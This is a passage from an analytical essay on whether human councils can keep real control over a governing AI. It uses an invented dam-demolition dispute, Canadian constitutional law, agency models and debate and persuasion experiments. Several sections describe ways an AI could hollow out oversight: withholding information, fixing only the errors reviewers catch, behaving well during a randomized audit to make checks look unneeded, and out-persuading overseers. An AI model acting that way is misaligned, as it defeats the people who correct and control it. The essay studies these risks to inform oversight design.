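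Letting a third party settle disputes does not have to create an endless chain of judges. In France, a referendum or a joint session of parliament can amend the constitution to overcome a ruling of the Constitutional Council. The chain leads back to the voters and their representatives, and none of these bodies is supreme in every respect.

One remaining difficulty is that a governing AI might not comply with a ruling against it. In 1795 the French politician Emmanuel Sieyès proposed a constitutional jury to which a minority in the legislature could appeal. Antoine Thibaudeau objected that a majority that had already exceeded its powers would not submit to the jury's ruling.

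The other difficulty is competence. Rost argues that people need an independent measure of success to judge an AI's record, and that checking whether the measure captures what they value may require abilities they lack. Rules can give a forum authority over a dispute but not the ability to understand it, so escalation achieves little if no available forum has that ability.

### Canada's shifting last word

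Constitutional theory has three answers to the dilemma: the last word can differ by subject, expire, or pass back and forth. Canada's constitution uses all three. Its Charter of Rights and Freedoms lets courts strike down laws, but section 33, the "notwithstanding clause", lets a legislature keep a law in force despite certain Charter rights. Each use of the clause lasts for up to five years, and the legislature can renew it.

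Quebec used the notwithstanding clause in 2019 to protect Bill 21, which bans teachers, police officers and some other public employees from wearing religious symbols at work. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld most of the law in November 2026, according to *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026), a summary by court staff. But the clause does not cover democratic rights, so all seven judges struck down a rule that would have made elected members of Quebec's legislature uncover their faces.

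The rest of the law is safe for now, but Quebec, which renewed its use of the clause in 2024, must decide in 2029 whether to renew it again, according to Torys' *Notwithstanding, But Not Without Scrutiny* (2026), a law firm's account of the ruling. In CityNews' *Supreme Court of Canada upholds most of Quebec’s secularism law* (2026), the chair of the school board that led the challenge called the ruling "the end of the legal road" but said the board would keep lobbying legislators before that decision.

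The idea that courts and legislatures share the last word predates this case. Hogg and Bushell (1997), in *The Charter Dialogue between Courts and Legislatures*, examined 65 cases in which a court had struck down a law under the Charter. Legislatures responded in about 80% of them, usually within two years. Hogg and Thornton (1999) concluded that court review was the start of a dialogue rather than "a veto over the politics of the nation". Dixon, in *The Supreme Court of Canada, Charter Dialogue, and Deference*, sees this idea as a promising middle path between judicial and legislative supremacy. Roach, in *Sharpening the Dialogue Debate*, discusses "second look" cases, in which a court judges the law that a legislature passed in reply to an earlier ruling.

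Hogg and Bushell themselves asked whether two institutions can have a dialogue when one must obey the other. A legislature that rewrites a law to satisfy a court may simply be complying, so a high rate of legislative replies does not show that the legislature and the court share the last word. The notwithstanding clause is better evidence, because it lets a legislature keep a law that a court would otherwise strike down.

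The judges held, by four to three, that a court may still declare that a law protected by the clause infringes rights. They issued no declaration about Bill 21, because one of the four would instead have struck down its main restrictions on grounds of sex equality. The court may return to the question, since in March 2027 it will hear a case from Saskatchewan about such declarations (Hartery, 2026, *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*).

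The three dissenting judges thought that such declarations would draw courts into abstract disputes. Quebec's law would stand whatever the court said, and the province chose not to argue that any infringements were justified. Maddock's opinion article *Judges should stay out of Quebec's notwithstanding clause fight* quotes the chief justice's warning that a declaration "loses much of its persuasive force" when the state does not defend its law. The same could happen in the basin if a forum's ruling could not affect the demolition. The AI would have little reason to make its best case, and the forum would hear only one side. The rules could require the AI to argue its case fully before proceeding.

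### How far the Canadian replies apply to an AI

Dividing the last word between humans and an AI by subject works only if someone can enforce the boundaries. Rost describes three ways an AI's field could grow. Legislatures might give it more tasks because it had done well, a crisis might push it beyond its mandate, or the subjects might overlap so much that nobody could separate them.

Canadian courts enforce limits of this kind. *A New Constitutional Guarantee of Judicial Review* (2026) describes a July ruling on a law that limited court review of conflict-of-interest decisions. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the law could not remove the minimum review the constitution guarantees. The basin's right to escalate would need similar protection. Otherwise, the AI could persuade the council to abolish it and then face no further challenge.

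An expiry date suits decisions that people can undo. If the AI's irrigation shares lapsed every five years unless the council renewed them, farmers could live with a bad allocation while they campaigned against it. But an expiry date would not reverse a demolition. Three judges in the Quebec case thought that legislatures may not use the clause to impair rights permanently. The basin could adopt a comparable rule that an AI with temporary authority may not make permanent changes without separate approval.

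Passing a dispute back and forth favours whoever can keep going longest. The challenge to Bill 21 took seven years and cost the school board more than 1 million Canadian dollars. A governing AI could draft a new plan after every ruling with almost no effort, while the villagers would have to find lawyers and experts each time. A limit on the number of rounds would help them, but it would raise again the question of who decides after the last round.

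### Where the dispute over the dam could end

The table compares four ways to settle the invented dispute. It is an illustration and draws on published sources only where the text below it names them.

| Final forum | What it needs to know | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Referendum | What each group would gain or lose, and how far to trust the forecast | The majority sacrifices the villages, or voters accept a persuasive case they cannot check |
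| Human court | What the AI's mandate and the basin's rules allow | The legal question depends on a forecast that the judges cannot assess |
| Second AI | The river data and what residents value | It repeats the first AI's mistakes or has aims of its own |
| Fixed default | Whether the act is reversible and whether the dispute is still open | Waiting does more harm than acting, or objectors never let the dispute end |

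A referendum best suits the part of the dispute about values. Residents do not need to understand river forecasts to say how much the villages should give up for the farms downstream. But if the villages had 4,000 of the basin's 200,000 voters, they could win the right to a referendum and still lose the vote overwhelmingly. Requiring a separate majority in the villages would protect them but would also give them a veto. Whoever wrote the question and supplied the facts would have a lot of influence, so the AI should not do both.

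A court could answer a narrower question. Rost argues that using an override must not require abilities that the body holding it lacks. Judges can decide whether the AI's mandate mentions demolition, or whether the village has a working replacement for its wells, without reproducing the forecast. But Rost also points out that court review assumes judges can tell when an institution has exceeded its authority. If the mandate allowed demolition "when necessary to prevent serious flooding", the judges would have to assess the forecast. The basin's founders could partly avoid this by writing conditions that an engineer can inspect.

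A second AI could rerun the forecast and might find the missing wells. If the two systems agreed, they might both rely on the same faulty data. If they disagreed, people would have to choose between two analyses they could not follow. Giving the second AI the last word on everything would make people submit to it instead of the first. Having it give evidence to a court would be safer, although that still depends on whether people can tell when its evidence is reliable.

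A fixed default requires the least knowledge. The usual argument for not taking irreversible actions is that waiting preserves a choice, since people can demolish a dam later if they leave it standing but cannot bring it back once it is gone. Assis builds his scheme on a similar principle, that a decision cannot go ahead without a valid way to undo it.

Such a default can be expensive. In the earlier calculation about delay, the expected loss from a wrong demolition was 20 million and each day of waiting cost 0.5 million, so keeping the dam for more than 40 days would cost more on average than it saved, even if the default prevented every mistake. If the chance of error were 20% instead of 2%, the break-even point would be 400 days. People might still prefer the default if they distrusted the AI's estimate of its own error rate, or if they thought it unfair to impose a permanent loss on the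 villages for other people's benefit.

The default also depends on what counts as doing nothing. If the dam is cracking, leaving it alone could destroy the valley, which is as irreversible as demolishing the dam. Almost every act, even releasing water, is irreversible in some respect. The rule would therefore need a list of protected things, such as dams, wells and homes, and an exception for dangers that independent gauges confirm.

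A default also gives power to anyone who can keep a dispute open. If one council member could refer the demolition again after every ruling, that member would in effect have a veto. The basin could prevent this by allowing a second referral only when the court decided that there was new evidence.

The basin could also combine these forums. A court would decide whether the mandate covered demolition, with a second AI giving evidence on the forecast. If the mandate covered it, residents would vote on whether the gain justified the villages' loss, and the dam would stay up until both steps were complete. Judges would settle the legal question and voters the moral one, so no single body would have the last word on everything. The weak point is that both would rely on a forecast that neither could fully check.

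## How a formal power becomes ceremonial

A human council can hold every power described so far, use them all regularly and still change nothing. A power over some class of decisions is ceremonial if people exercise it but the decisions turn out as they would have if the power had never existed.

That comparison has to cover what the AI proposes as well as what happens to its proposals. Suppose the AI in the river basin wants to demolish the dam but expects the council to suspend the plan, so it adds a pipeline for the hill village before showing the plan to anyone. The council approves it without objection. Nobody has used the delay power, but without it the village would have no pipeline. In *Man and His Government*, the political scientist Carl Friedrich calls this kind of influence the "rule of anticipated reactions".

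How often people use a power is therefore a poor guide to whether it matters:

| | The power changes outcomes | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| People use it often | Working power | Ceremonial power |
| People rarely use it | Latent power | Dead letter |

Britain's one-month rule for money bills is probably a latent power, because the Commons has never needed it but the Lords know they would lose if they tried to block a bill.

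A power can also change outcomes for the worse. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines effective human oversight as oversight that "reduces occurrence and severity of harms". A council that kept blocking good flood defences would fail that test, but its power would not be ceremonial, because it would still affect whether the defences were built.

### Dignified and efficient institutions

Bagehot divided old constitutions into "dignified" parts, which win people's reverence, and "efficient" parts, which do the work of governing. The Queen headed the first and the prime minister the second. Bagehot argued that the dignified parts were useful, though practical people thought otherwise, because a constitution has to gain authority before it can use it, and ceremony wins the loyalty that the efficient parts then rely on to govern.

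He also described a power passing from one part to the other while its legal form stayed the same. In the eighteenth century the Crown actually chose the ministers, so a prime minister had to manage the palace as well as Parliament. By the 1860s Parliament in effect chose the prime minister, but ministers were still the Queen's servants in name. A human council could lose its influence over an AI in the same way, without anyone amending the council's rules.

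A ceremonial council might still do some good by making residents more willing to accept the AI's decisions. But if they accept the demolition because they believe 60 people have checked it, they are relying on a check that did not happen. The council may also fail to win their loyalty. Bagehot thought no legislature could create the reverence people felt for a monarchy, because that reverence came from long habit.

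### Rubber-stamping

A council can lose influence by knowing too little. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a principal holds formal authority and an agent works for her. Here the council is the principal and the AI is the agent.

The two parties face several possible projects that look identical at first, some of them very harmful. The council finds out what each project would bring with probability *E*, and the AI does so with probability *e*. There are then three possible outcomes:

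- If the council is informed, it picks the project it likes best, whatever the AI recommends.
- If only the AI is informed, it recommends its own favourite. The council approves, because choosing blindly could be disastrous and the AI's favourite is usually worth something to the council.
- If neither is informed, they do nothing.

The AI's choice therefore prevails in a share (1 − *E*)*e* of cases. The table shows this share for an AI that is almost always informed (*e* = 0.99).

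| Chance that the council is informed (*E*) | Council's choice prevails | AI's choice prevails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 79% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 94% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 98% |

In every row, the council has an unrestricted right to overrule the AI. A council with only challenge powers would have less influence, because the AI could go ahead even when the council was informed and opposed.

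The model also explains why a sensible council might let *E* fall. The better the AI serves the council, the less reason members have to study its plans. Let *B* be the value to the council of its favourite project, and let α be the fraction of that value the council gets on average from the AI's favourite. If the council stays uninformed, it can expect α*eB*, so becoming informed is worth (1 − α*e*)*B*. With *e* = 0.99, that is about half of *B* when α is 0.5, 11% when α is 0.9 and 2% when α is 0.99.

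This is harmless as long as α stays high. In the model α is fixed and both sides know it, but a real council would have to estimate it from experience. A council that had stopped studying the AI's plans would be among the last to notice if the AI's aims drifted.

In a company, inattention has a benefit that partly makes up for this loss of control. Subordinates work harder to find good projects when their boss is unlikely to overrule them, so Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best arrangement gives managers more people than they can properly supervise. A governing AI would probably collect river data whether or not anyone was likely to overrule it, so an inattentive council would give up control and get little in return.

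Aghion and Tirole also find that an agent may want to keep its principal uninformed. Let β be the fraction of its best outcome that the AI gets when the council picks the project. The AI gains from helping the council learn more only if β is greater than *e*, so when *e* is 0.99, the two sides' interests must match almost perfectly. An agent that nobody can overrule has no such motive to hide information. Giving a council power over an AI could therefore give the AI a reason to withhold what the council needs to know, although this assumes that the AI cares about getting its own way and not about keeping people informed.

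In the model, time pressure and having several principals can also lead to rubber-stamping. A principal who must decide quickly checks little or not at all. An agent with a project its principal would dislike may therefore submit it late, though a principal who knows this should look harder at late proposals. When several principals share the benefits of checking, each may leave the work to the others. But if studying a plan gets much harder the more of it one person does, many part-time checkers can do better than one. For example, the 60 council members could each study a different chapter of the demolition plan.

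*Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports of officers in an active conflict who approved the outputs of AI-assisted targeting systems in as little as 20 seconds, which they spent mainly confirming a demographic characteristic. The officers had the formal power to refuse, but they neither examined nor understood how the systems had classified people.

An uninformed council can still withhold approval until the AI provides evidence. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole explain that their principal approves everything only because, in the basic model, the agent's preferred project is never worse for her than doing nothing. If one of the projects would harm her and the agent has verifiable evidence, she can withhold approval until the agent proves that its project is not the harmful one. The basin council could likewise keep the demolition suspended until the AI produced well measurements that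 an engineer could check. The council would need checkable evidence to exist and a delay long enough that the AI would be worse off refusing to provide it.

### False alarms

A council can also lose influence because the AI improves, even if the council remains just as able. In this invented example, the council objects to 60% of the AI's bad decisions and 10% of its good ones. The table shows the results over 10,000 decisions as the AI's error rate falls.

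| AI's error rate | Objections | Correct objections | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500 | 600 | 40% |
| 1% | 1,050 | 60 | 5.7% |
| 0.1% | 1,005 | 6 | 0.6% |

The council raises almost the same number of objections in the last two rows and catches the same proportion of errors. But nearly all its objections are now false alarms, because good decisions far outnumber bad ones. Someone who investigated 100 objections in the last row would have about a 55% chance of finding no correct ones, and might understandably stop reading them.

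It would be a mistake to give up on objections entirely. Even in the last row, an objection raises the probability that a decision is bad about sixfold. That is far too weak a reason to cancel the decision, but it may justify checking it again. If a wrong demolition would cost 1,000 million, a 0.6% chance of error is an expected loss of 6 million, and a second survey of the wells would cost much less. The same objection to one hour's gate setting might not justify any further work.

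The council could also object more selectively. If it challenged only 1% of good decisions while still catching 60% of bad ones, its objections would be right 38% of the time when the AI's error rate is 1%, and 5.7% of the time when it is 0.1%. Reducing false alarms tenfold roughly offsets a tenfold fall in the AI's error rate. But a council that objected less would probably also miss more errors.

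The example takes the AI's error rate as known, but the recorded rate could be too low. If nobody investigates the objections the AI rejects, the errors they would have revealed never enter its record. The record then looks better than it should, which seems to justify ignoring the next objection too. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes a related problem, "calibration debt", in which people come to rely on a system more than the evidence warrants. Repeated satisfactory use builds trust, and severe failures may be too rare to correct it. The paper is a perspective piece and does not measure how common this is.

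The council's 60% detection rate might not last either. A capable AI could learn which mistakes the council notices and fix those before publishing a plan. The remaining errors would be the ones people find hardest to see. Experiments can test how well less capable judges find such errors.

### Objections about values

The calculation assumes that a decision is good or bad regardless of what the council thinks of it. That assumption works for a claim about wells, which somebody can measure, but it is harder to apply to an objection that the plan places too great a burden on the reservoir villages to benefit farms downstream. An AI's record of accurate forecasts doesn't show how often its judgements about fairness are wrong.

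Rost uses two ideas from political philosophy that help explain the difference. The first is David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of concluding that someone has the right to rule because they know more. The second is that self-government has value for a community even when an outsider would produce better results. On either view, a villager who says "we do not agree to this" is withholding consent, not making a prediction that could turn out to be a false alarm.

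Measuring the AI's error rate on values would require a standard of success, and people might disagree about that standard. If each plan for the basin were scored by total farm output plus flood damage avoided, the AI could have an excellent record while treating the villages badly. An objection to the scoring method would then look like another false alarm.

People can still be mistaken about values. A member may misunderstand what a plan would do, contradict a principle they hold elsewhere, or present a private interest as a matter of justice. Many objections also combine factual claims with value judgements. For example, "You are sacrificing our village" contains a prediction about the wells and a judgement about what the village is owed.

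The council could ask objectors to separate these claims and handle each by its own procedure, but somebody would have to sort them. If the AI sorted them, it could treat a complaint about fairness as a claim of factual error and dismiss it by citing its own record. Objectors doing the sorting would have a reason to present every doubt about the forecast as a matter of principle.

### Dependence

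A council might be well informed, object rarely and be right every time, yet have no influence because no one needs its cooperation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people for two reasons: people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and institutions need people to work, pay taxes, serve in armies and staff offices. Kulveit and colleagues think it is easy to underestimate how much this dependence matters, because no society has yet had to do without it.

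Officials and soldiers can limit what any government does by refusing orders. If AI replaced most human labour, a government could raise its revenue from AI companies and run its offices and police with machines, so citizens would have much less to withhold from it. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to a *rentier state*, which lives on income such as oil revenue and can become less responsive to citizens because it depends less on their taxes.

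In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, democratic procedures can remain in place. Politicians still formally make decisions, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Oversight boards still meet, though they may need one AI system's help to review another. This can happen without any AI plotting or seizing power, because governments and companies that insist on human involvement fall behind competitors that do not.

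Suppose that when the basin AI takes charge, 400 people operate gates, inspect dams and collect water charges. These workers could stop work if the AI ignored the council's objection to the demolition. Ten years later, machines do almost all of these jobs, and most of the charges come from automated factories. The council has the same rights, but it no longer has 400 workers who could stop work in its support. In the human cases described earlier, objections tended to succeed when someone else could act on them later, and automation removes the people who could do so here.

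This explanation for ceremony has the least direct evidence of those discussed here. It is a forecast based largely on historical comparisons, not all of which support it. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions can survive new sources of revenue. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. But AI development depends on functioning economies and states, so if the loss of human influence damaged those, it might also slow the AI progress that was causing it.

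Kulveit and colleagues do not think it is enough for individual AI systems to follow their designers' intentions, even if an AI that cared about people's views would listen to them without needing their labour. An AI that faithfully served a government that did not need its citizens would do little for them.

### Checks that fail together

Rost's analysis gives a reason to doubt that a council with several different powers would be safe if one of them became ceremonial. He sets six tests for any AI in a governing role and applies each to a human institution first, then to his bounded superintelligent authority, the AI with a limited constitutional mandate described earlier.

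| Test | Question | Human example | Result for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can people assess the reasons for its decisions? | A risk-scoring tool used in US sentencing | Fails; needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Must it explain itself, and can someone penalise it? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | The Roman dictatorship | Depends on technical progress |
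| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its power over them? | The European Commission | Fails; needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | The EU's yellow card | Fails; better design might help |
| Resilience | Would the wider system survive its failure? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails; better design might help |

Legitimacy fails if people cannot follow the AI's reasoning even when they have full access to it. Non-domination, as the philosopher Philip Pettit defines it, means that no one has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with others, even if it is never used. A benevolent AI could fail this test by being too capable for anyone to restrain. Subsidiarity fails because an AI that outperforms every human institution can always justify taking on another task. Resilience fails because everything depends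 on one system.

Legitimacy, accountability and non-domination usually act as separate checks on human institutions. A central bank may explain its reasoning poorly, but legislators can still question its governor and eventually choose another. They have economists on staff and can see whether inflation is on target. Rost argues that when an AI is far more capable than its overseers, all three checks weaken together because each relies on the overseers' ability to judge the AI's work. He classes accountability as a technical problem that might be solved, but admits this label may understate the difficulty.

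Three safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail together one time in a thousand if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they all fail from a single shared cause.

The basin's challenge powers share this kind of weakness. Members need to understand a forecast to write a good objection, to find errors during a delay, and to explain the dispute to a court, so a council that could not understand forecasts might lose the value of all three powers at once. Some protections depend much less on that understanding, such as a rule that the dam stays up while a dispute is open, or an engineer outside the AI's control who holds the explosives. Rost suggests limiting an AI to fields in which people can judge the results even if they cannot follow the reasoning.

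Rost's conclusion depends partly on why people cannot follow the AI. If they only lack the tools to inspect its reasoning, he accepts that the failure of legitimacy would be a technical problem that better tools could solve. But he expects the reasoning to be beyond human understanding, because an AI restricted to thoughts people could follow would lose much of its advantage.

Rost also considers the objection that his argument is circular. His tests come from democratic theories that require people to understand and contest their rulers, so an AI that by definition exceeds human understanding seems bound to fail them. He replies that the tests give mixed results for human institutions. Central banks largely pass the accountability test, for example, while the sentencing tool partly fails the legitimacy test. He adds that the failures are informative because they expose an assumption political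 theory had never needed to state, namely that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds.

The first reply only partly works. Mixed results for human institutions show that the tests can tell good arrangements from bad ones when the capability gap is modest, but not that an AI with a very large gap could ever pass. Rost also calls a gap "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the AI well enough to sustain these checks, so some of the failures follow from the definition. His analysis is more useful for identifying which safeguards rely on the same human ability than for showing how capable an AI must be before they fail.

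### How to detect a ceremonial power

The share of objections that change a decision is the easiest thing to count, but a low share does not prove that the AI is ignoring people. In the example above with an error rate of 1%, an AI that responded perfectly would change its decision after only 5.7% of objections. The council would do better to have independent experts investigate a random sample of the objections that the AI rejected. If they found that many of those objections were right, the AI would be disregarding good advice.

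The AI could also raise the share by conceding small points. If it accepted 12 objections in a year, but all of them concerned dates and wording and none changed how water was allocated, the council would have had little influence. Some changes that follow an objection also have other causes, as the European Commission's withdrawal of Monti II probably did.

Counting changes also misses plans that the AI altered in advance or never proposed. Aghion and Tirole make the same point about companies, where a count of how often bosses overrule their staff must be corrected for projects that the staff knew would be rejected. The basin could require the AI to record its first draft before considering the council's likely reaction, but this record would be only as reliable as the AI.

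A lottery would give better evidence. Before each season, the basin could randomly exempt half of its irrigation plans from challenge and tell the AI which ones. If hill villages received 12% of the water under plans open to challenge and 9% under the others, the power to challenge would have raised their share by three percentage points, even if nobody had objected to anything. Villages under the exempt plans would be worse off, and nobody should try this with a dam. An AI that understood the purpose of the lottery might also treat both groups equally well until it ended, to make the council's power appear unnecessary.

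Approvals need as much scrutiny as objections. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers give reasons when they agree with an AI as well as when they disagree, and that someone audit a sample of the agreements for rubber-stamping. It also suggests that reviewers form their own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation. Kasneci and Kasneci propose that reviewers justify their decisions in their own words. Reviewers whose reasons merely repeat the AI's summary, or who approve a 300-page plan in two minutes, are probably not checking what they approve.

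These records would also help distinguish rubber-stamping from restraint. Aghion and Tirole point out that a superior may intervene only in important matters so that subordinates keep their initiative in other matters. The council's approvals would look the same in both cases, but a restrained council could name the faults it had noticed and explain why it let them pass.

If these checks suggest a power has become ceremonial, the next step is to find out why. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on earlier research that gives four requirements for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and suitable intentions. A council that understands that a plan is bad but cannot stop the crews needs stronger rights. If it can stop them but does not understand the plan, it needs experts. If its members have lost interest,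 it may need fewer cases or different members.

Aghion and Tirole suggest another test, which is to see whom people lobby. Farmers who lobby the council for more water presumably think it can get them some. If they go straight to the AI instead, or to the company that maintains it, they have probably concluded that the council makes no difference. They could be wrong, but they have a strong incentive to find out who really decides.

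## Can a less capable judge assess a stronger system?

Objections, delays and appeals are useful only if people can tell a bad decision from a good one. We can measure this ability by how often people oppose the AI when it is wrong and how often they oppose it when it is right. Their overall accuracy is not enough to show it. If the AI in the river basin gets 99 decisions in 100 right, a council member who approves everything will also be right 99% of the time but will never catch an error. Experiments have measured similar abilities, using systems far weaker than a governing AI.

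### People reviewing an algorithm's advice

Some US courts use a commercial program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes how the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled on its use in *State v. Loomis*. The court could not verify the method, which the developer kept as a trade secret. It let judges consider the scores but required written warnings about the program's limitations and did not allow a score to determine a sentence.

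A judge who receives a warning like this knows that some scores are wrong but not which ones. The judge can trust every score a little less, but that treats accurate and inaccurate scores alike. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. A judge with one defendant in court could not see whether that defendant's score was among the mistakes. Research that Rost cites found COMPAS barely better at predicting reoffending than untrained volunteers, so the capability gap was not the obstacle. A statistician with access to the method could have checked it.

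Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding or stopping them. Lawmakers have postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Rost points out that standards bodies will translate terms such as "human oversight" into technical specifications. A specification can require a stop button and a trained operator, but the operator still has to recognise when to press the button.

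Experiments suggest that people often judge a system badly when it is better than they are. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but people usually made the AI's results worse when it was better. The studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction. A governing AI is by definition the better of the two, so these results count against letting a council replace its decisions. They count less against letting the council object, which only makes the AI reconsider.

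In the first of two studies of their own, Recchia and colleagues had 192 online participants discuss difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always correct. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This gave them no overall advantage, but it improved their accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. The second result matters more for a council, because its purpose is to catch the AI's errors.

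In the second study, participants researched the model's answers online, and one group also received research guidance from the model. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong. The earlier calculation about delay assumed that more time gives people a better chance of finding an error, but this study suggests that it can also make them more confident in a wrong answer.

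In an earlier, more encouraging experiment, people who talked to a model outperformed both unaided people and the model alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that participants may have used their own answer when they knew it and deferred to the model when they did not. That strategy works only as long as people know things the model does not.

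### What persuasion shows about judgement

A council that questions an AI also gives it a chance to change the members' minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well current AI systems persuade people, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a human or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

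The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions relative to the comparison group, and how much further the AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
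| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. In the fourth experiment, the AI persuaded people to give 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional canvassers did.

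The AI may have given people good reasons to change their opinions, and the experiments could not establish whether the policies were right, so a change of opinion was not necessarily an error. The fact-checking results are more informative about people's judgement. If people could recognise false claims, they should have been more suspicious of persuaders who made many of them. But the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people thought the persuader had "lied or made things up" (the correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones. However, nobody had asked these people to look for errors, and no opponent pointed any out, so a council with time and staff might do better.

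The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. A council could therefore limit the length of the AI's answers, but it would still face an opponent as persuasive as an elite debater.

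When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's influence on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A suspension of several months might let some of the persuasion wear off before a council votes, though the study does not show how quickly the influence faded.

### Debate between two AI systems

Research on *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, often tries to give a persuasive AI an equally persuasive opponent. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the best-known version, called *debate*, in 2018. It works as follows:

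1. Someone poses a question with two competing answers, and each of two equally capable AIs defends one of them.
2. Each AI presents its argument.
3. Over a fixed number of rounds, each AI reads what the other has written and replies.
4. A weaker judge, which can be a person or another AI, reads the exchange and picks an answer.
5. If the debate is part of training, the winner receives a reward, so both AIs learn to produce arguments that convince the judge.

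The method assumes that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. Suppose one AI tells the basin council that the hill village's wells will survive the demolition, and another disputes this. Council members cannot rerun the forecast, but if the second AI points out that the forecast contains no readings from the wells, they can check that one fact.

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an answer the experimenters assigned to it. The assigned answer is correct half the time. Consultancy resembles a council that hears only from the governing AI.

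*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments. In 2024, Khan and colleagues gave debaters a text that the judge could not see. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, who were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Consultancy had the opposite pattern. According to Recchia and colleagues, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, so their accuracy fell.

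Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, used AI judges on a wider range of tasks. When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate offered little advantage over letting the judge answer alone. It could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them. A governing AI would have more data than the council and reason better. These early results suggest that debate can help when the judge lacks data, because a debater can quote it, but they give less reason to expect help when the judge cannot follow the reasoning.

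### Recent tests with human judges

People usually enter a political dispute with opinions already formed. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tests whether debate still works in that case. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. In 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions, they judged claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources.

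Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy under consultancy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The advantage of debate was clear for people with mainstream views, but for sceptics it was smaller and could have been due to chance. In 140 of the consultancy sessions, the AI argued for a false answer to a judge who had started with the correct one, and the judge ended up wrong about half the time. A council that hears only the governing AI runs the same risk, and its members would not notice that they had given up a correct view.

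Carro and colleagues used a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and 507 human judges without expertise in the subjects. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false general belief about the topic. In the main test, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy again did not improve it.

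The judges' final accuracy is less impressive than their improvement. A coin toss would be right half the time, so slightly more than half of the improvement only brought the judges up to chance. Debate appears to have been better at weakening false beliefs than at making judges reliable.

Combining several people's answers worked better. When Carro and colleagues put judges into groups and weighted each vote by the judge's stated confidence, accuracy after the debate reached 65.3%. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards. The groups were small, and the voting figures come from a reanalysis of data collected for other tests. Still, these results suggest that council members should record their individual verdicts before discussing a case.

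Confident judgements were also more often correct. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of all judgements after the debate were correct, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. A council could give priority to objections whose supporters are very sure, but only 28% of judgements were that confident, so it would have to set aside most of its members' judgements. Consultancy made judges more confident but not more accurate, so confidence is a safer guide after people have heard both sides.

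### What happens as the gap widens

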